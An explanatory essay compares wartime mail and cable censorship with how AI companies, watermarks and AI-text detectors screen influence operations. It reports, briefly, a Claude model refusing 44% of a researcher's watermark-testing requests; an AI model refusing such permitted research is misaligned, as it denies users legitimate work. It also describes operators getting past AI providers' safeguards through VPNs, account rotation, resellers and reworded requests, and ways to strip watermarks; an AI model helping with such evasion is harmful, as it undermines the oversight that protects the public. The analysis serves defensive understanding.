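The effect of cable censorship is hard to measure, because nobody can know how many ships would have sunk without it. The Office called its cable censorship "wholly successful" and reported that enemy interception of communications had caused no loss of or damage to merchant ships during the war. McDaniel finds the statement cautiously worded and notes that the Office would not have wanted to blame losses on its own failures.

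### Bermuda and the transatlantic air mail

Before the war, Britain planned to use its sea power to intercept German mail at Liverpool and Gibraltar. The Bermuda Collectors Society's *A Study of Imperial Censorship in Bermuda*, a postal-history exhibit that draws on declassified records and a survey of 7,800 censored envelopes, explains why the plan failed. In May 1939 Pan Am began carrying mail across the Atlantic by flying boat, beyond the navy's reach. Germany then conquered Scandinavian and western European countries whose mail the plan had covered, and Italy entered the war. The censors closed their Gibraltar station on 15 June 1940.

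Bermuda was a possible replacement because Pan Am's flying boats had been stopping there since September 1939. Two censors began opening the mail they carried on 18 January 1940. Nine days later, a stamp collector in Berlin complained to a correspondent that the British were now holding up the air mail in Bermuda. The collector added that two cards had just arrived together, but only one had an English censor's stamp. Correspondents could evidently track where mail was being screened.

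The new chokepoint at Bermuda depended on the American airline Pan Am choosing to land there. American diplomats and businesses protested at once, and from March to August 1940 Pan Am flew many of its services past the island. German correspondents used these flights to avoid the censors, who could still examine mail that went by sea. Air mail could also be intercepted if a plane had to stop at Bermuda, as happened with a letter posted in Rome on 13 June, which the censors opened.

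Later in 1940, all Pan Am flights were again stopping at Bermuda or Trinidad. The censorship service leased two resort hotels emptied by the war and filled them with staff, including many of the examiners from Gibraltar. They worked at tables of 15 to 20, and each table had specialists in subjects such as banking or languages. By July 1941 there were about 700 examiners, making this the largest operation of the war for examining mail in transit between other countries.

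Senders then tried other detours. Some sent letters across Russia, and others wrote instructions on the envelope to route them via LATI, an Italian airline that flew between Italy and South America from December 1940. The postage on some of these letters was 4.5 times Pan Am's rate to New York, so the detour added 3.5 times the ordinary postage. If the censors stopped one letter in ten, a letter had to be worth more than 35 times its ordinary postage to justify the expense. The Italian Ministry of Culture used the route for official mail. A German immigrant in New York who believed that "the British steal all the mail in Bermuda" advised relatives to wait instead.

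The war closed both detours in 1941. The Russian route ended when Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June, and LATI's service stopped in December, three days after Pearl Harbor.

Surviving envelopes prove that people used these routes but not what share of the mail went that way, especially since collectors prize unusual ones. The dates are better evidence, because they show senders using a gap within months of its opening and paying several times the normal price once it closed. Bermuda is therefore a clear case of displacement. It also shows that a screener can recover a chokepoint, though here that required Pan Am to resume its stops.

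### The abolitionist mailing of 1835

People avoiding the censors at Bermuda wrote to correspondents who expected to hear from them and could agree on another route. A campaigner trying to persuade strangers has less choice of route, because strangers won't go looking for the message. This makes the last point before delivery a much stronger chokepoint.

In the summer of 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society in New York mailed well over 100,000 newspapers and pamphlets, many of them to ministers, politicians and other prominent white Southerners who had not asked for them. When a steamship brought a large batch to Charleston, South Carolina, on 29 July, the postmaster, Alfred Huger, held them at the post office. That night a group of men broke in and took them, and the next evening a large crowd watched them burn. Huger asked the postmaster in New York to stop forwarding such papers, and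 he did. Postmaster General Amos Kendall admitted that he had no legal power to ban them but declined to condemn the postmasters' actions.

President Andrew Jackson asked Congress to outlaw the abolitionist mailings. Congress refused, and in 1836 made it an offence for postmasters to hold back mail unlawfully. Many Southern postmasters still did so. They could act without legal backing as long as they controlled the only practical route to a town's readers and their neighbours supported them.

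The abolitionists largely gave up on mailing the South and concentrated on Northern audiences and on petitioning Congress against slavery in Washington, D.C. In May 1836 the House of Representatives responded with a rule that set these petitions aside without discussion, and it kept such a rule until 1844. The number of petitions increased, with hundreds of thousands of signatures, and the abolitionists gained support from Northerners who cared little about slavery but objected to restrictions on the mail and on the right to petition.

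The postmasters succeeded on their own terms, since they kept the message from most of its intended readers, but they also helped the campaign find a larger audience elsewhere. Unlike a spy reporting to Berlin, a sender who wants to persuade people can change the audience as well as the route.

In his final report to the government, Price warned that censorship could never restrain editorial opinion and criticism and should not be used to try, according to Papers Past's *Must Be Limited*, a newspaper report of December 1945.

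### Sign-up pages and identity checks

Online platforms have a chokepoint that resembles the American cable censors' rule that telegrams include the full name and address of both sender and recipient. McDaniel tells of a censor who applied this rule to a message from London signed only "George" and learned that the sender was George Rex of Buckingham Palace. Such a rule works only if people tell the truth. In early 1942, a Seattle woman received a letter "returned" from Buenos Aires with her name and address on the envelope, though she had never written it.

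Platforms try to verify new users by making them confirm an email address or phone number, and sometimes show an identity document. A phone check proves only that the user can receive a message at that number, not who the user is. But it makes large numbers of accounts more expensive to open, and a number that appears on several accounts can link them.

A letter-writer had to get past the censor with every letter, but an account has to pass a sign-up check only once and can then post for years. Anyone who buys an existing account avoids the check altogether. Platforms therefore have to keep watching accounts after they open, which means they still have to tell bots from people.

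Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Istanbul technology company that managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X for a political campaign in Malaysia, with software that made each account look established before using it. Operators also evaded Anthropic's own checks. The company blocks access from Iran, but Iranian propagandists got in with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

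### AI companies as screeners

AI companies form a chokepoint that wartime censors lacked. A censor could read a letter only after its author had mailed it. A company such as Anthropic runs its model on its own computers, so an operator who drafts propaganda with Claude sends the plans and drafts to the company before publishing the result.

Anthropic argues that an AI company may see an influence operation while the operators are still choosing targets and writing material, whereas social media companies usually see it when its posts are already circulating. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes nine influence operations and rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to six.

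| Operation | What the operators made with Claude | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio campaign in the Central African Republic | Scripts, loyalty contracts for staff and forged government documents | 4 |
| French advertising agency working on six continents | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Turkish company targeting Malaysia | Voter-targeting tools and dashboards for fake accounts | 2 |
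| Staff and contractors supplying Russian state media | Articles and broadcast copy | No single rating |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals and invented personas | 3 |
| One operator in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| Network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Messages impersonating a real activist | 2 |
| Kenyan political marketer | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
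| Operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Ghost-written UN testimony and files on critics | 3 |

The report supports the claim that the company can see things a platform can't. Operators gave Claude their employment contracts, target lists and internal manuals. The Iranian users who had disguised their location named their institutions and jobs in conversation. A platform that saw only the finished posts would have had to infer much of this.

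There is less support for the idea that seeing an operation early leads to disrupting it early. In all nine cases, some of the material had already appeared in public. The French agency's sites had published at least 8,913 articles, and the Russian-run station was broadcasting every day. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they had built an audience, which is a more modest achievement than stopping them before they published. Two of the nine cases began with tips, one from investigators who track Russia's Wagner Group and one from OpenAI. But Anthropic chose these cases for being notable, and an operation stopped at the planning stage would leave less to write about, so the nine can't show how often early disruption succeeds.

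Anthropic also cannot follow an operation once it goes live, and relies on public research and other companies to learn what happened next. OpenAI works similarly. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated posts led investigators to a fake expert institute in Israel with a website full of copied academic work.

OpenAI has the longer public record. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in the 20 months to October 2025, though that total includes scams and cyberattacks as well as propaganda. The company has since reported several more influence campaigns, including the "false front" cases. As with platform takedowns, the count doesn't show how many operations the company missed.

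An AI company has options similar to a censor's. Its model can refuse a request, much as a censor cuts a passage, and the company can ban the account or pass information to the authorities. A refusal also has the same drawback as the censor's stamp, because the sender learns what the screener objects to. When Claude identified a document for the Malaysian campaign as political defamation, the operator negotiated milder wording and continued. Claude refused to name real people as militants in the Central African Republic, so the operator attributed the material to anonymous sources instead.

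### Open-weight models, resellers and paid staff

The easiest way to use AI without going through a company is to run an open-weight model privately. Its developers publish the numbers that training produced, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. No company can see the requests or cut off access.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company had seen actors move to open-source models when its safeguards or bans caused them too much friction, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. In the clearest example, a consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to build a system for intercepting mobile communications, which the government later ran locally with other models.

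OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives an example from propaganda. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The campaign appears to have gone ahead without ChatGPT, which OpenAI learned only because the same user later asked the model to edit status reports. The reports described a much larger effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own computers.

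However, some operators don't switch to other services when access is restricted. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of users, probably in China, who used VPNs to reach ChatGPT although they could have run Chinese models at home. OpenAI couldn't determine why. Convenience and better English are both plausible reasons, and either would mean that switching to Chinese models still has disadvantages. The campaigns gained almost no attention.

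Other operators keep the same model but hide who is using it. Anthropic found people using accounts from third-party services and, in hacking cases, stolen access keys. These markets are risky for buyers too. One group of resellers advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly connected customers to a different model and collected the login details of anyone who signed up.

Operators can also pay people. The Chinese campaign had hundreds of staff, and Anthropic reports that agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to push a message. In such cases, a ban raises the operator's wage bill but doesn't end the operation.

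How much an AI company can achieve depends on how much the text matters to a campaign's reach. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to explain much of the difference. Similarly, the campaigns in Anthropic's cases reached their widest real audiences through radio and television. Losing access to Claude may slow down a scriptwriter in Bangui, but the radio station keeps its listeners. Blocking the accounts and broadcasters that carry the message would therefore disrupt these campaigns more than blocking access to the model that drafts it.

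### Proof of personhood and privacy

A platform could make its sign-up page much harder to avoid by requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. In 2024 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities proposed one version, called personhood credentials. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, then puts one on the applicant's phone. When the person joins a website, the phone produces a mathematical proof that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. It also produces a code that stays the same on every visit to that site but is different for other sites. The website can therefore refuse a second account without learning the person's name, and two websites can't compare codes to identify a shared user.

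Such a limit would affect some senders far more than others. The operator with 29 Claude accounts could keep only one. The company with 1,000 accounts on X would need 1,000 people willing to lend or sell their credentials. But the Chinese campaign spread its thousands of accounts over scores of platforms. If it had 300 employees and each opened one account on each of 20 platforms, it would have 6,000 accounts without breaking the rule. Proof of personhood therefore mainly defends against automation, and would do much less against a government that can afford staff.

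The main objection concerns privacy. The mathematics can hide a person's identity from the website, but the issuer still has to check that each applicant is real and has not applied before. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, does this by scanning people's irises. Kenya suspended World's enrolment in 2023 and Spain ordered a temporary halt in 2024, both over how the company handled personal data. A government that acts as issuer could also refuse credentials to its critics. If major platforms required credentials, those critics would lose their accounts, and the government would not need to censor their posts.

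Simpler identity checks are even riskier, because a platform that stores a passport scan with an account can link every post to a name. Protesters in the Arab Spring hid their names to avoid that. Axios reports that Iranian operators used Claude to build a browser extension that harvested the identities of social network users, so there is demand for such records. Wartime censorship also intruded on private life, but the United States closed its Office of Censorship in November 1945, three months after Japan surrendered. Platforms that introduce identity checks because of AI have no comparable date for ending them.

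## Hidden signals: secret writing and machine-written text

A hidden signal is something in a permitted message that only an informed reader can recognise, so an examiner could read every word of a letter and still miss it. It may be on the paper, such as invisible ink, or in the choice of words. An openly encrypted letter doesn't count, because any censor can see that it is secret and stop it.

In wartime, senders hid signals in their messages and screeners searched for them. AI companies now hide signals in the text their models generate, and whoever sends that text may want to remove them.

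### Inks, microdots and letters about dolls

Early invisible inks appeared only under heat or a particular chemical, so a censor who tried the wrong one saw nothing. During the First World War, Allied chemists found that iodine vapour collected wherever a pen had disturbed the fibres of the paper, whatever the ink. German agents responded by dampening the whole sheet, which disturbed all the fibres. Allied laboratories then began testing letters for dampening, which couldn't recover the message but showed the censors whose mail to watch.

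Censors could find secret ink by examination alone, even when nobody suspected the letter's writer. Bernews' *Wartime Spies Who Read The Mail In Bermuda* (2019), which reviews a history by the stamp expert Horst Augustinovic, describes censors on the island looking for secret ink, microdots and codes during the Second World War. According to the review, coded messages intercepted there led to the break-up of German spy rings in the United States.

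A microdot is a photograph of a document, shrunk to the size of a full stop and stuck to an ordinary piece of paper. The FBI obtained four in August 1941 from Dusko Popov, a British double agent whom German intelligence had sent to New York. Loftis writes in *FBI Skullduggery* that each dot could hold up to half a page of typing. Kross, writing for the Warfare History Network, says one was attached to a telegram Popov carried and held a list of questions for him to answer. The FBI learned of these dots from an agent who had changed sides, rather than by examining mail. Even after the FBI knew about microdots, a German agent in Mexico who made them resumed sending them when he bribed his way out of a camp in July 1942.

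An open code gives ordinary words an agreed second meaning, so examining the paper won't reveal it. In February 1942, American censors intercepted a letter to Buenos Aires about a "wonderful doll hospital" where the writer had left three "Old English dolls" for repair, and passed it to the FBI because the contents were odd. The bureau's account, *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman*, explains that FBI cryptographers interpreted the dolls as warships and the hospital as a shipyard.

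Four more letters to the same address came back, marked "Address Unknown", to the women named on the envelopes as senders. These women, including the one in Washington State who had never written hers, gave the letters to the FBI. One woman suspected Velvalee Dickinson, a New York doll dealer whom she had been slow to pay. The FBI matched the letters to Dickinson's typewriter and to machines at hotels where she had stayed. Dickinson later admitted writing all five letters and received the maximum sentence for evading censorship.

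The censors had caught one of the five letters. The others came to light because the address in Buenos Aires had stopped working and because Dickinson had forged the names of real customers. If the address had still worked, the FBI might have had only one strange letter with a false name.

### Prisoner-of-war letter codes

British prisoners of war had more success. MI9, the branch of British intelligence that helped them escape, used coded letters to communicate with camps across Europe. John Pryor, a naval officer captured during the evacuation of Dunkirk, wrote such letters to his father. University of Plymouth's *John Pryor Letter* describes how he hid requests for maps and passports in words at fixed intervals. Certain common words marked a switch to a second system based on the alphabet. Vermont Public's *World War II Code Is Broken Decades After POW Used It* (2013) reports that in one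 passage, the first letters of his words concealed information about the submarine HMS Undine.

The letters had to pass German censors unnoticed and then attract the attention of British ones. Prisoners used a particular word or an underlined signature to show British intelligence that a letter held a message. According to CrimeReads, MI9 at first kept in touch with prisoners' families, but later gave the censors a watch list so they could forward the letters directly. Officials also warned relatives that some letters would read a little strangely. Great War Album's *Hidden Messages and Code Words* describes how prisoners in the First World War had improvised codes, based on private knowledge, that they hoped their families would understand.

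Pryor's letters reached home. He could no longer fully remember the code, and a mathematician had to recover it about 70 years later. The senders appear to have beaten the German censors, but the surviving evidence is biased in their favour. Any letters the censors stopped would be missing from the family's papers, and censors who had broken the code might have let letters through to keep reading them.

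Censors also used up time looking for codes in innocent mail. British censors kept a file of the codes they had found. Hall (2025), in *Document of the Week*, gives the example of a letter from a Spanish convent in Lisbon to one in Britain. The nuns had replaced words with drawings. For *queridas* ("dear"), they drew a wound (*herida*) between the letters K and S. Someone had to decode the drawings to learn that the letter was harmless.

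### Destroying signals without finding them

A screener can avoid some of this work by changing or banning anything that might carry a signal. American censors banned chess by post because a list of moves can conceal a message. They also deleted lovers' X's, moved the hands of watches in parcels, and replaced loose stamps and blank paper. Censors could do this without suspecting the sender, but they also disrupted many innocent games and altered many innocent love letters.

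V-mail had a similar effect on secret writing, although the United States introduced it to save cargo space. Staff photographed letters to and from the armed forces, shipped the film and printed small copies at the other end. Lynn Heidelbaugh, a curator at the US National Postal Museum, explains in Smithsonian magazine's *Before Email There Was V-Mail* that the recipient got a photograph of the handwriting, without the perfume on the stationery. Any invisible ink or microdots also stayed behind with the original paper. Americans sent more than 550 million pieces of V-mail between June 1942 and April 1945, but preferred ordinary letters. Photography left the wording intact, so a code hidden in a letter about dolls would have worked as well in V-mail as in ordinary mail.

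Rewording could disrupt codes that survived V-mail. British censors reworded telegrams that seemed to pose a minor risk, which would destroy a signal that depended on exact words. In one often-told case, a censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient apparently exposed a code by wiring back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

But rewording could also create a signal. Irving recounts that a censor accidentally put a pattern of vowels into the 1944 telegram to Basel, and another part of the censorship then had a false positive to investigate.

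### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described a general form of this contest at a 1983 conference, in a paper published as Simmons (1984), *The Prisoners’ Problem and the Subliminal Channel*. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden handles all their messages and will stop any that look secret. They have to hide the plan in messages that look harmless.

A passive warden only reads messages, so the prisoners need a signal that nobody will notice. An active warden also alters messages, so the signal must survive the changes too. The German censors who passed Pryor's letters acted as passive wardens, while a British censor who reworded a telegram acted as an active one.

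An active warden who alters every message doesn't need to know which ones contain signals, but has to leave the innocent ones usable. Whatever survives the changes can still carry a signal. A censor could rephrase every sentence about a damaged doll, and the letter could still tell its recipient that a ship was under repair. To remove that signal, the censor would have to change the subject of the letter or stop the letter from being delivered.

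### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a statistical mark that an AI company places in its model's output so that the text's origin can be recognised later. This reverses the wartime roles, because the company plants the signal and hopes it will survive, while a propagandist who uses the model can act as the active warden and reword the text. Rewording takes some effort, but unlike a censor, the propagandist does not have to worry about innocent correspondents.

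Google has used a watermarking method called SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024. Anthropic adopted a version for new Claude models in August 2026, when a European Union rule on marking AI output took effect, and has since extended it to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark adds no hidden characters. It relies on the many points in a text where several words would do equally well. A random number normally decides which word is used, and the watermark replaces that number with one derived from a secret key.

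A simplified version has four steps:

1. The model calculates how likely each possible next word is, as usual.
2. The program combines the key with the preceding few words to give every candidate a 0 or a 1. These values look random to anyone without the key.
3. It draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with a 1. If both have the same value, it picks either at random.
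4. A detector with the key later recalculates the values and counts how often the text contains a word with a 1.

Suppose a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and", and the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a 50% chance each. The key gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0. The program draws twice and keeps the word with the higher score. Both draws will be "grey" a quarter of the time and "overcast" another quarter. In the remaining half, the program draws one of each and keeps "grey", so "grey" appears 75% of the time. After different preceding words, the key may give "overcast" the 1 instead, so neither word becomes more common overall.

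If a text contains 100 choices like this, about 75 will match the key, compared with about 50 in unmarked text. Unmarked text would reach 75 by luck less than once in a million tries. With only 20 choices, the expected 15 matches are much weaker evidence, because unmarked text would reach 15 about once in 50 tries. If someone replaces half of the 100 words without knowing the key, the expected number of matches falls to 62.5, which unmarked text would reach about once in 100 tries.

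SynthID-Text uses several rounds of such comparisons, but it faces the same limits. Where only one word is correct, as in "2 + 2 =", the watermark has no choice to affect. Proofreading also leaves little trace, because the model supplies only a few corrections.

### Tests of the watermark

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. They generated answers to 500 questions with and without the watermark and set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. The detector recognised 39% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (words or word fragments) and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens. On computer code it did little better than chance.

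Two hundred tokens is around 150 words. A 280-character post contains only about 70 tokens, so this detector would miss most single posts. A screener could combine many posts from one account, provided the same watermarked model had written them. The trained detector that comes with the software might also work better on short texts than the simple average the researchers used.

The watermark changed the measured quality of the prose no more than running the same model again with different random numbers did. It therefore harms innocent users much less than rewording harmed people who sent telegrams.

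Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, more than 10,000 GitHub users had bookmarked a tool that supposedly removed the watermark, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Earlier research reviewed by Nemecek and colleagues found that light edits usually leave the watermark detectable, while thorough rewriting greatly weakens it. A theoretical result also shows that someone who can generate rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that preserves the text's quality, though some propagandists may not make the effort.

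Outsiders have trouble establishing even whether a deployed model has a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect a watermark in Claude without the key. A published test, applied to Claude Fable 5.1 in ten set-ups, found nothing. In a redesigned test, the model wrote out a long number and then chose one of four fruits. A watermark should make the choice depend on the digits just before it. The share of answers naming the fruit the model chose most often varied by 57 percentage points across different final digits, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet watermarked.

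The result was formally inconclusive, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some numbers more often than others. Stronger evidence came in November, after Anthropic had watermarked the other two models. Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 to 47 points with the same prompts and no refusals, though Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect. An open-weight model with no watermark also varied by 59 points in a similar test, so a large variation alone is weak evidence of a watermark. Desyatirikov reasonably concludes that a watermark is the most likely explanation for Fable's behaviour. The signal is evidently hard to detect without the key, so readers who lack the key will also find it hard to check what Anthropic says about it.

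The key-holder decides who can look for the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers and researchers. Social media companies are not among the examples, although they are the first to screen suspicious posts. A positive result would show them only that Claude had probably processed the text. If someone writes a post and has Claude translate it, the translation will carry the mark because Claude chose all the words. A negative result is even less informative, since the post might come from another company's model, or from an open-weight model whose operator has left out the watermark.

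Claude also attaches a provenance record, a signed note of its involvement, to images and some other files. The signature makes the note hard to forge. But the note is stored alongside the picture in the file's data, so converting or re-saving the file can remove it, much as V-mail delivered a letter's handwriting without its paper.

### Detecting AI text without a watermark

Other detectors need no help from the AI company. Some use a language model to measure how predictable each word in a text is, because machine-written text tends to follow a model's likely choices more closely than human writing does. Others are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Both types depend on people and models writing differently, since there is no planted signal to find. OpenAI withdrew a detector of this kind in 2023 because of its low accuracy. Some detectors also flag text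 by non-native English writers as machine-written unusually often, since a limited vocabulary is more predictable.

Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and co-authors at the University of Maryland argued in 2023 that such detectors must get weaker as models approach human writing. Their argument uses the total variation distance, D, which is the largest difference between the chance that a machine-written text falls into some category and the chance that a human-written one does. D is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. A detector that flags 1% of human texts can therefore flag at most 1% plus D of machine-written ones.

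This limits the detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The limit is

AUC ≤ 1/2 + D − D²/2

If D is 0.5, no detector can exceed 0.875. If better models reduce D to 0.2, the limit falls to 0.68, and if D is 0, no detector can do better than chance.

Souradip Chakraborty and co-authors, also at Maryland, replied that a screener can often examine more than one text. Suppose a writing habit appears in 60% of a model's posts and 40% of people's. Judging one post by this habit is right 60% of the time. Going by the majority of 25 independent posts is right about 85% of the time, and using 101 posts raises this to about 98%. As long as some difference remains, a screener with enough text will be able to detect it. This requires many posts from the same source, so an operator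 can make detection harder by spreading posts over many accounts or mixing human and machine writing. The two arguments are compatible, since a screener can learn more from an account's many posts than from a single post.

Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 real users of Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages for *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*. They then had two open-weight models imitate each user by replying at the same point in the same discussion with a message of similar length. Because each human message had a machine-written counterpart on the same subject, a classifier trained on the pairs couldn't succeed just by learning which topics bots discuss.

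The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.969 on messages from users it had not seen in training. The researchers then tried their detectors and several others on Fox8-23, the collection of bot and human Twitter accounts that earlier detectors also used. To score a whole account, they averaged the scores of its messages.

| Detector | How it works | AUC, one message | AUC, whole account |
|---|---|---|---|
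| Binoculars | Measures predictability with two language models | 0.550 | 0.688 |
| OSM-Det | Classifier trained on other AI text | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| Linguistic features | Classifier trained on the paired messages | 0.602 | 0.907 |
| mBERT | Neural network trained on the paired messages | 0.720 | 0.989 |

On outside data, even the neural network was only moderately good at judging a single message, but it separated accounts almost perfectly. With 20 messages per account, its AUC was already about 0.97. Every detector improved with more messages, as expected from Chakraborty's argument.

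The researchers also measured what makes detection harder. The best classifier's AUC was 0.990 for messages of more than 150 characters and 0.920 for those under 50. It fell from 0.978 to 0.961 when the larger of the two models wrote the messages, and from 0.986 to 0.953 when the models could draw on a user's replies in similar discussions. Each loss is small, but a sender could combine short messages, a stronger model and more background on the person being imitated. For Chinese, the AUC was only 0.733. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against banning accounts automatically based on these scores and want a person to review each case.

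The near-perfect result for accounts may also overstate how well detection works, because Fox8-23 predates today's models and contains only bots that were discovered because their posts revealed that a language model was writing. Four of Dickinson's five letters likewise came to light through the sender's mistakes. Bots that avoid such mistakes could be considerably harder to detect from their writing.

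## Finding rare cases: mail opening and bot scores

When bots are rare, a detector that makes few mistakes can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because even a small share of the many human accounts can outnumber the bots. CIA officers who opened Americans' mail during the Cold War had the same problem with letters.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, and its detector catches 95% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts. If 10% of accounts are bots, the detector flags 9.5 million bots and 0.9 million other accounts, so its precision is 91%.

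Now suppose the platform uses a detector with the same error rates to find accounts that foreign governments run, and that these make up 0.1% of the total. The detector catches 95,000 of the 100,000, but it also flags 1% of the other 99.9 million, or 999,000 accounts. Its precision is now 9%.

For a base rate b, a share of targets caught r and a false positive rate f,

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

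For half the flags to be right when b is 0.1%, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent account in 1,050. Published detectors often wrongly flag far more. The defence that Orenstein and Birman tested caught 85.5% of bots under attack, with a false positive rate of 13%. About 87% of its flags were right, but only because half the accounts in the test were bots. On the imaginary platform, a much smaller share of its flags would be right.

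| Share of accounts sought | Targets caught | False positive rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | 9.5 million | 0.9 million | 91% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 95,000 | 999,000 | 9% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 13% | 8.6 million | 11.7 million | 42% |
| 0.1% | 85.5% | 13% | 85,500 | 13 million | 0.7% |

The last row is probably optimistic because it assumes a bot detector works equally well on state-run accounts, many of which people operate by hand.

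### The CIA's New York mail project

From 1953 to 1973 the CIA secretly opened letters between the United States and the Soviet Union as they passed through New York. It had begun planning the project in 1952. A presidential commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller and a Senate committee under Frank Church later examined it.

According to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), a postal clerk brought two to six bags of mail to a locked room at the airport five days a week. About four CIA security officers sorted the 5,000 to 15,000 items, photographed envelopes and chose 35 to 75 letters to open. They loosened the glue with steam from a kettle, photographed the contents and put the letters back in the mail the next day. Two to six analysts at headquarters then read the copies.

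According to the Rockefeller Commission's chapter *The CIA's Mail Intercepts*, officers handled about 4,350,000 items in 1972, the project's last full year. They examined the outside of more than 2,300,000, photographed the outside of about 33,000 and opened some 8,700, or one item in 500. The Church Committee's yearly table has a slightly lower figure of 8,060 openings. Over the whole project, the CIA counted 215,820 opened letters, about one in 131 of the 28.3 million its officers could have opened.

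Nobody knows how many of these letters came from spies. If spies had sent 40 of the 4,350,000 items in the last year, officers choosing letters at random would have opened one spy's letter about every 12 years. To find more, they needed a good reason to choose one letter over another.

### Watch lists and "individual taste"

A watch list provides such a reason. Britain's wartime censors combined a general sample of the mail with a list of 1,681 names, which Irving says a records branch compiled with the security services. Letters to and from people already under suspicion have a higher base rate, so fewer openings are wasted. But screeners can't use a list to find people they haven't heard of, or a known suspect who uses a false name, as Velvalee Dickinson did. They can find unknown senders by sampling the general mail, but only if they open many innocent letters.

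The CIA's list began in the mid-1950s with ten to twenty names and grew to about 600. A 1957 memorandum proposed limiting it to five groups, including suspected Soviet agents and defectors who had resettled in North America. Officials soon added people who had written to someone on the list, and many others whose names had turned up in letters that were opened even though they bore no listed name, so opening one letter could lead to opening more. Later additions included the writer John Steinbeck, a Quaker charity and, at the FBI's request, groups opposed to the Vietnam War.

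*CIA Mail Watch List* (Wallach, 1975), a memorandum by a Church Committee staff member, reproduces some entries from the list. They include Lee Harvey Oswald, whom the CIA listed four years before he shot President Kennedy, but also the president of the company that makes Tootsie Rolls. The note on a man in Iowa reads "Listens to Radio Moscow".

Most of the letters the officers opened had no connection with the list. One CIA memorandum put the share that came from the list at 25%, and a sample by Wallach's team put it at about 20%. In the last full year, about 5,000 of the 8,700 openings came from the list, or 57%, so the officers had probably come to rely on it more. The CIA described the rest as random, but one officer testified that they followed "individual taste" and their own reading about current events. He liked letters from Central and South America that the Post Office had sent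 to New York by mistake.

The officers who chose letters for the CIA did so by taste and had no intelligence training. When internal reviewers objected to the lack of training, the officers' office defended it in writing. The CIA therefore had no trained guess about which letters mattered. It also could not estimate how often ordinary letters contained anything useful, which a properly random sample would have allowed.

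As a result, the CIA opened mail to or from Richard Nixon, Martin Luther King Jr. and at least three senators. One was Frank Church. A new project chief learned of his letter in August 1971, four years before the Senate inquiry. That December the CIA barred elected officials from the watch list, but told its officers neither to seek nor to avoid their letters. Any they opened went into a separate file in a safe.

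### Conflicting verdicts on its value

People who judged the project disagreed partly because they were looking for different things. James Angleton, who ran it as head of the CIA's counterintelligence staff, called it "probably the most important overview" of Soviet intelligence activities that his staff had. The staff explained why in a 1973 paper attached to a memorandum by Colby (1973), in *Mail Intercept Program*, arguing that no Soviet citizen could keep up a correspondence with the United States without the KGB's approval. If so, nearly every Soviet correspondent was of some interest, and the base rate was high.

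That argument depends on a very broad definition of a target. The paper mentions 21 Soviet exchange students with links to Soviet intelligence, but says other sources had identified them. It claims the letters revealed contacts and filled in background, which is plausible but hard to weigh against 215,820 openings.

The FBI received copies or summaries of 57,846 items, none of which led it to an illegal agent, meaning a spy living in the country under a false identity. Its official evaluations nevertheless called the material valuable. One from 1966 reported that the FBI had opened more than 260 cases and reopened 96, mostly because someone had travelled to the Soviet Union or had contacts there. A new case shows only that the FBI found someone worth investigating. The agent who handled the material for five years estimated that 95% of it was worthless because it contained nothing useful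 or the FBI already had the information.

The CIA's own inspectors also found little benefit. Their 1961 review found "no tangible operational benefits" for the division that worked on the Soviet Union, though they did not question the division's operational branches. According to the Church Committee's *Mail Opening* (1976), John Glennon, who led a more thorough review in 1969, testified that his team had interviewed most recipients of the material and found very little use of it outside the FBI. The CIA's head of security, whose staff opened the mail, said his office got no benefit from it.

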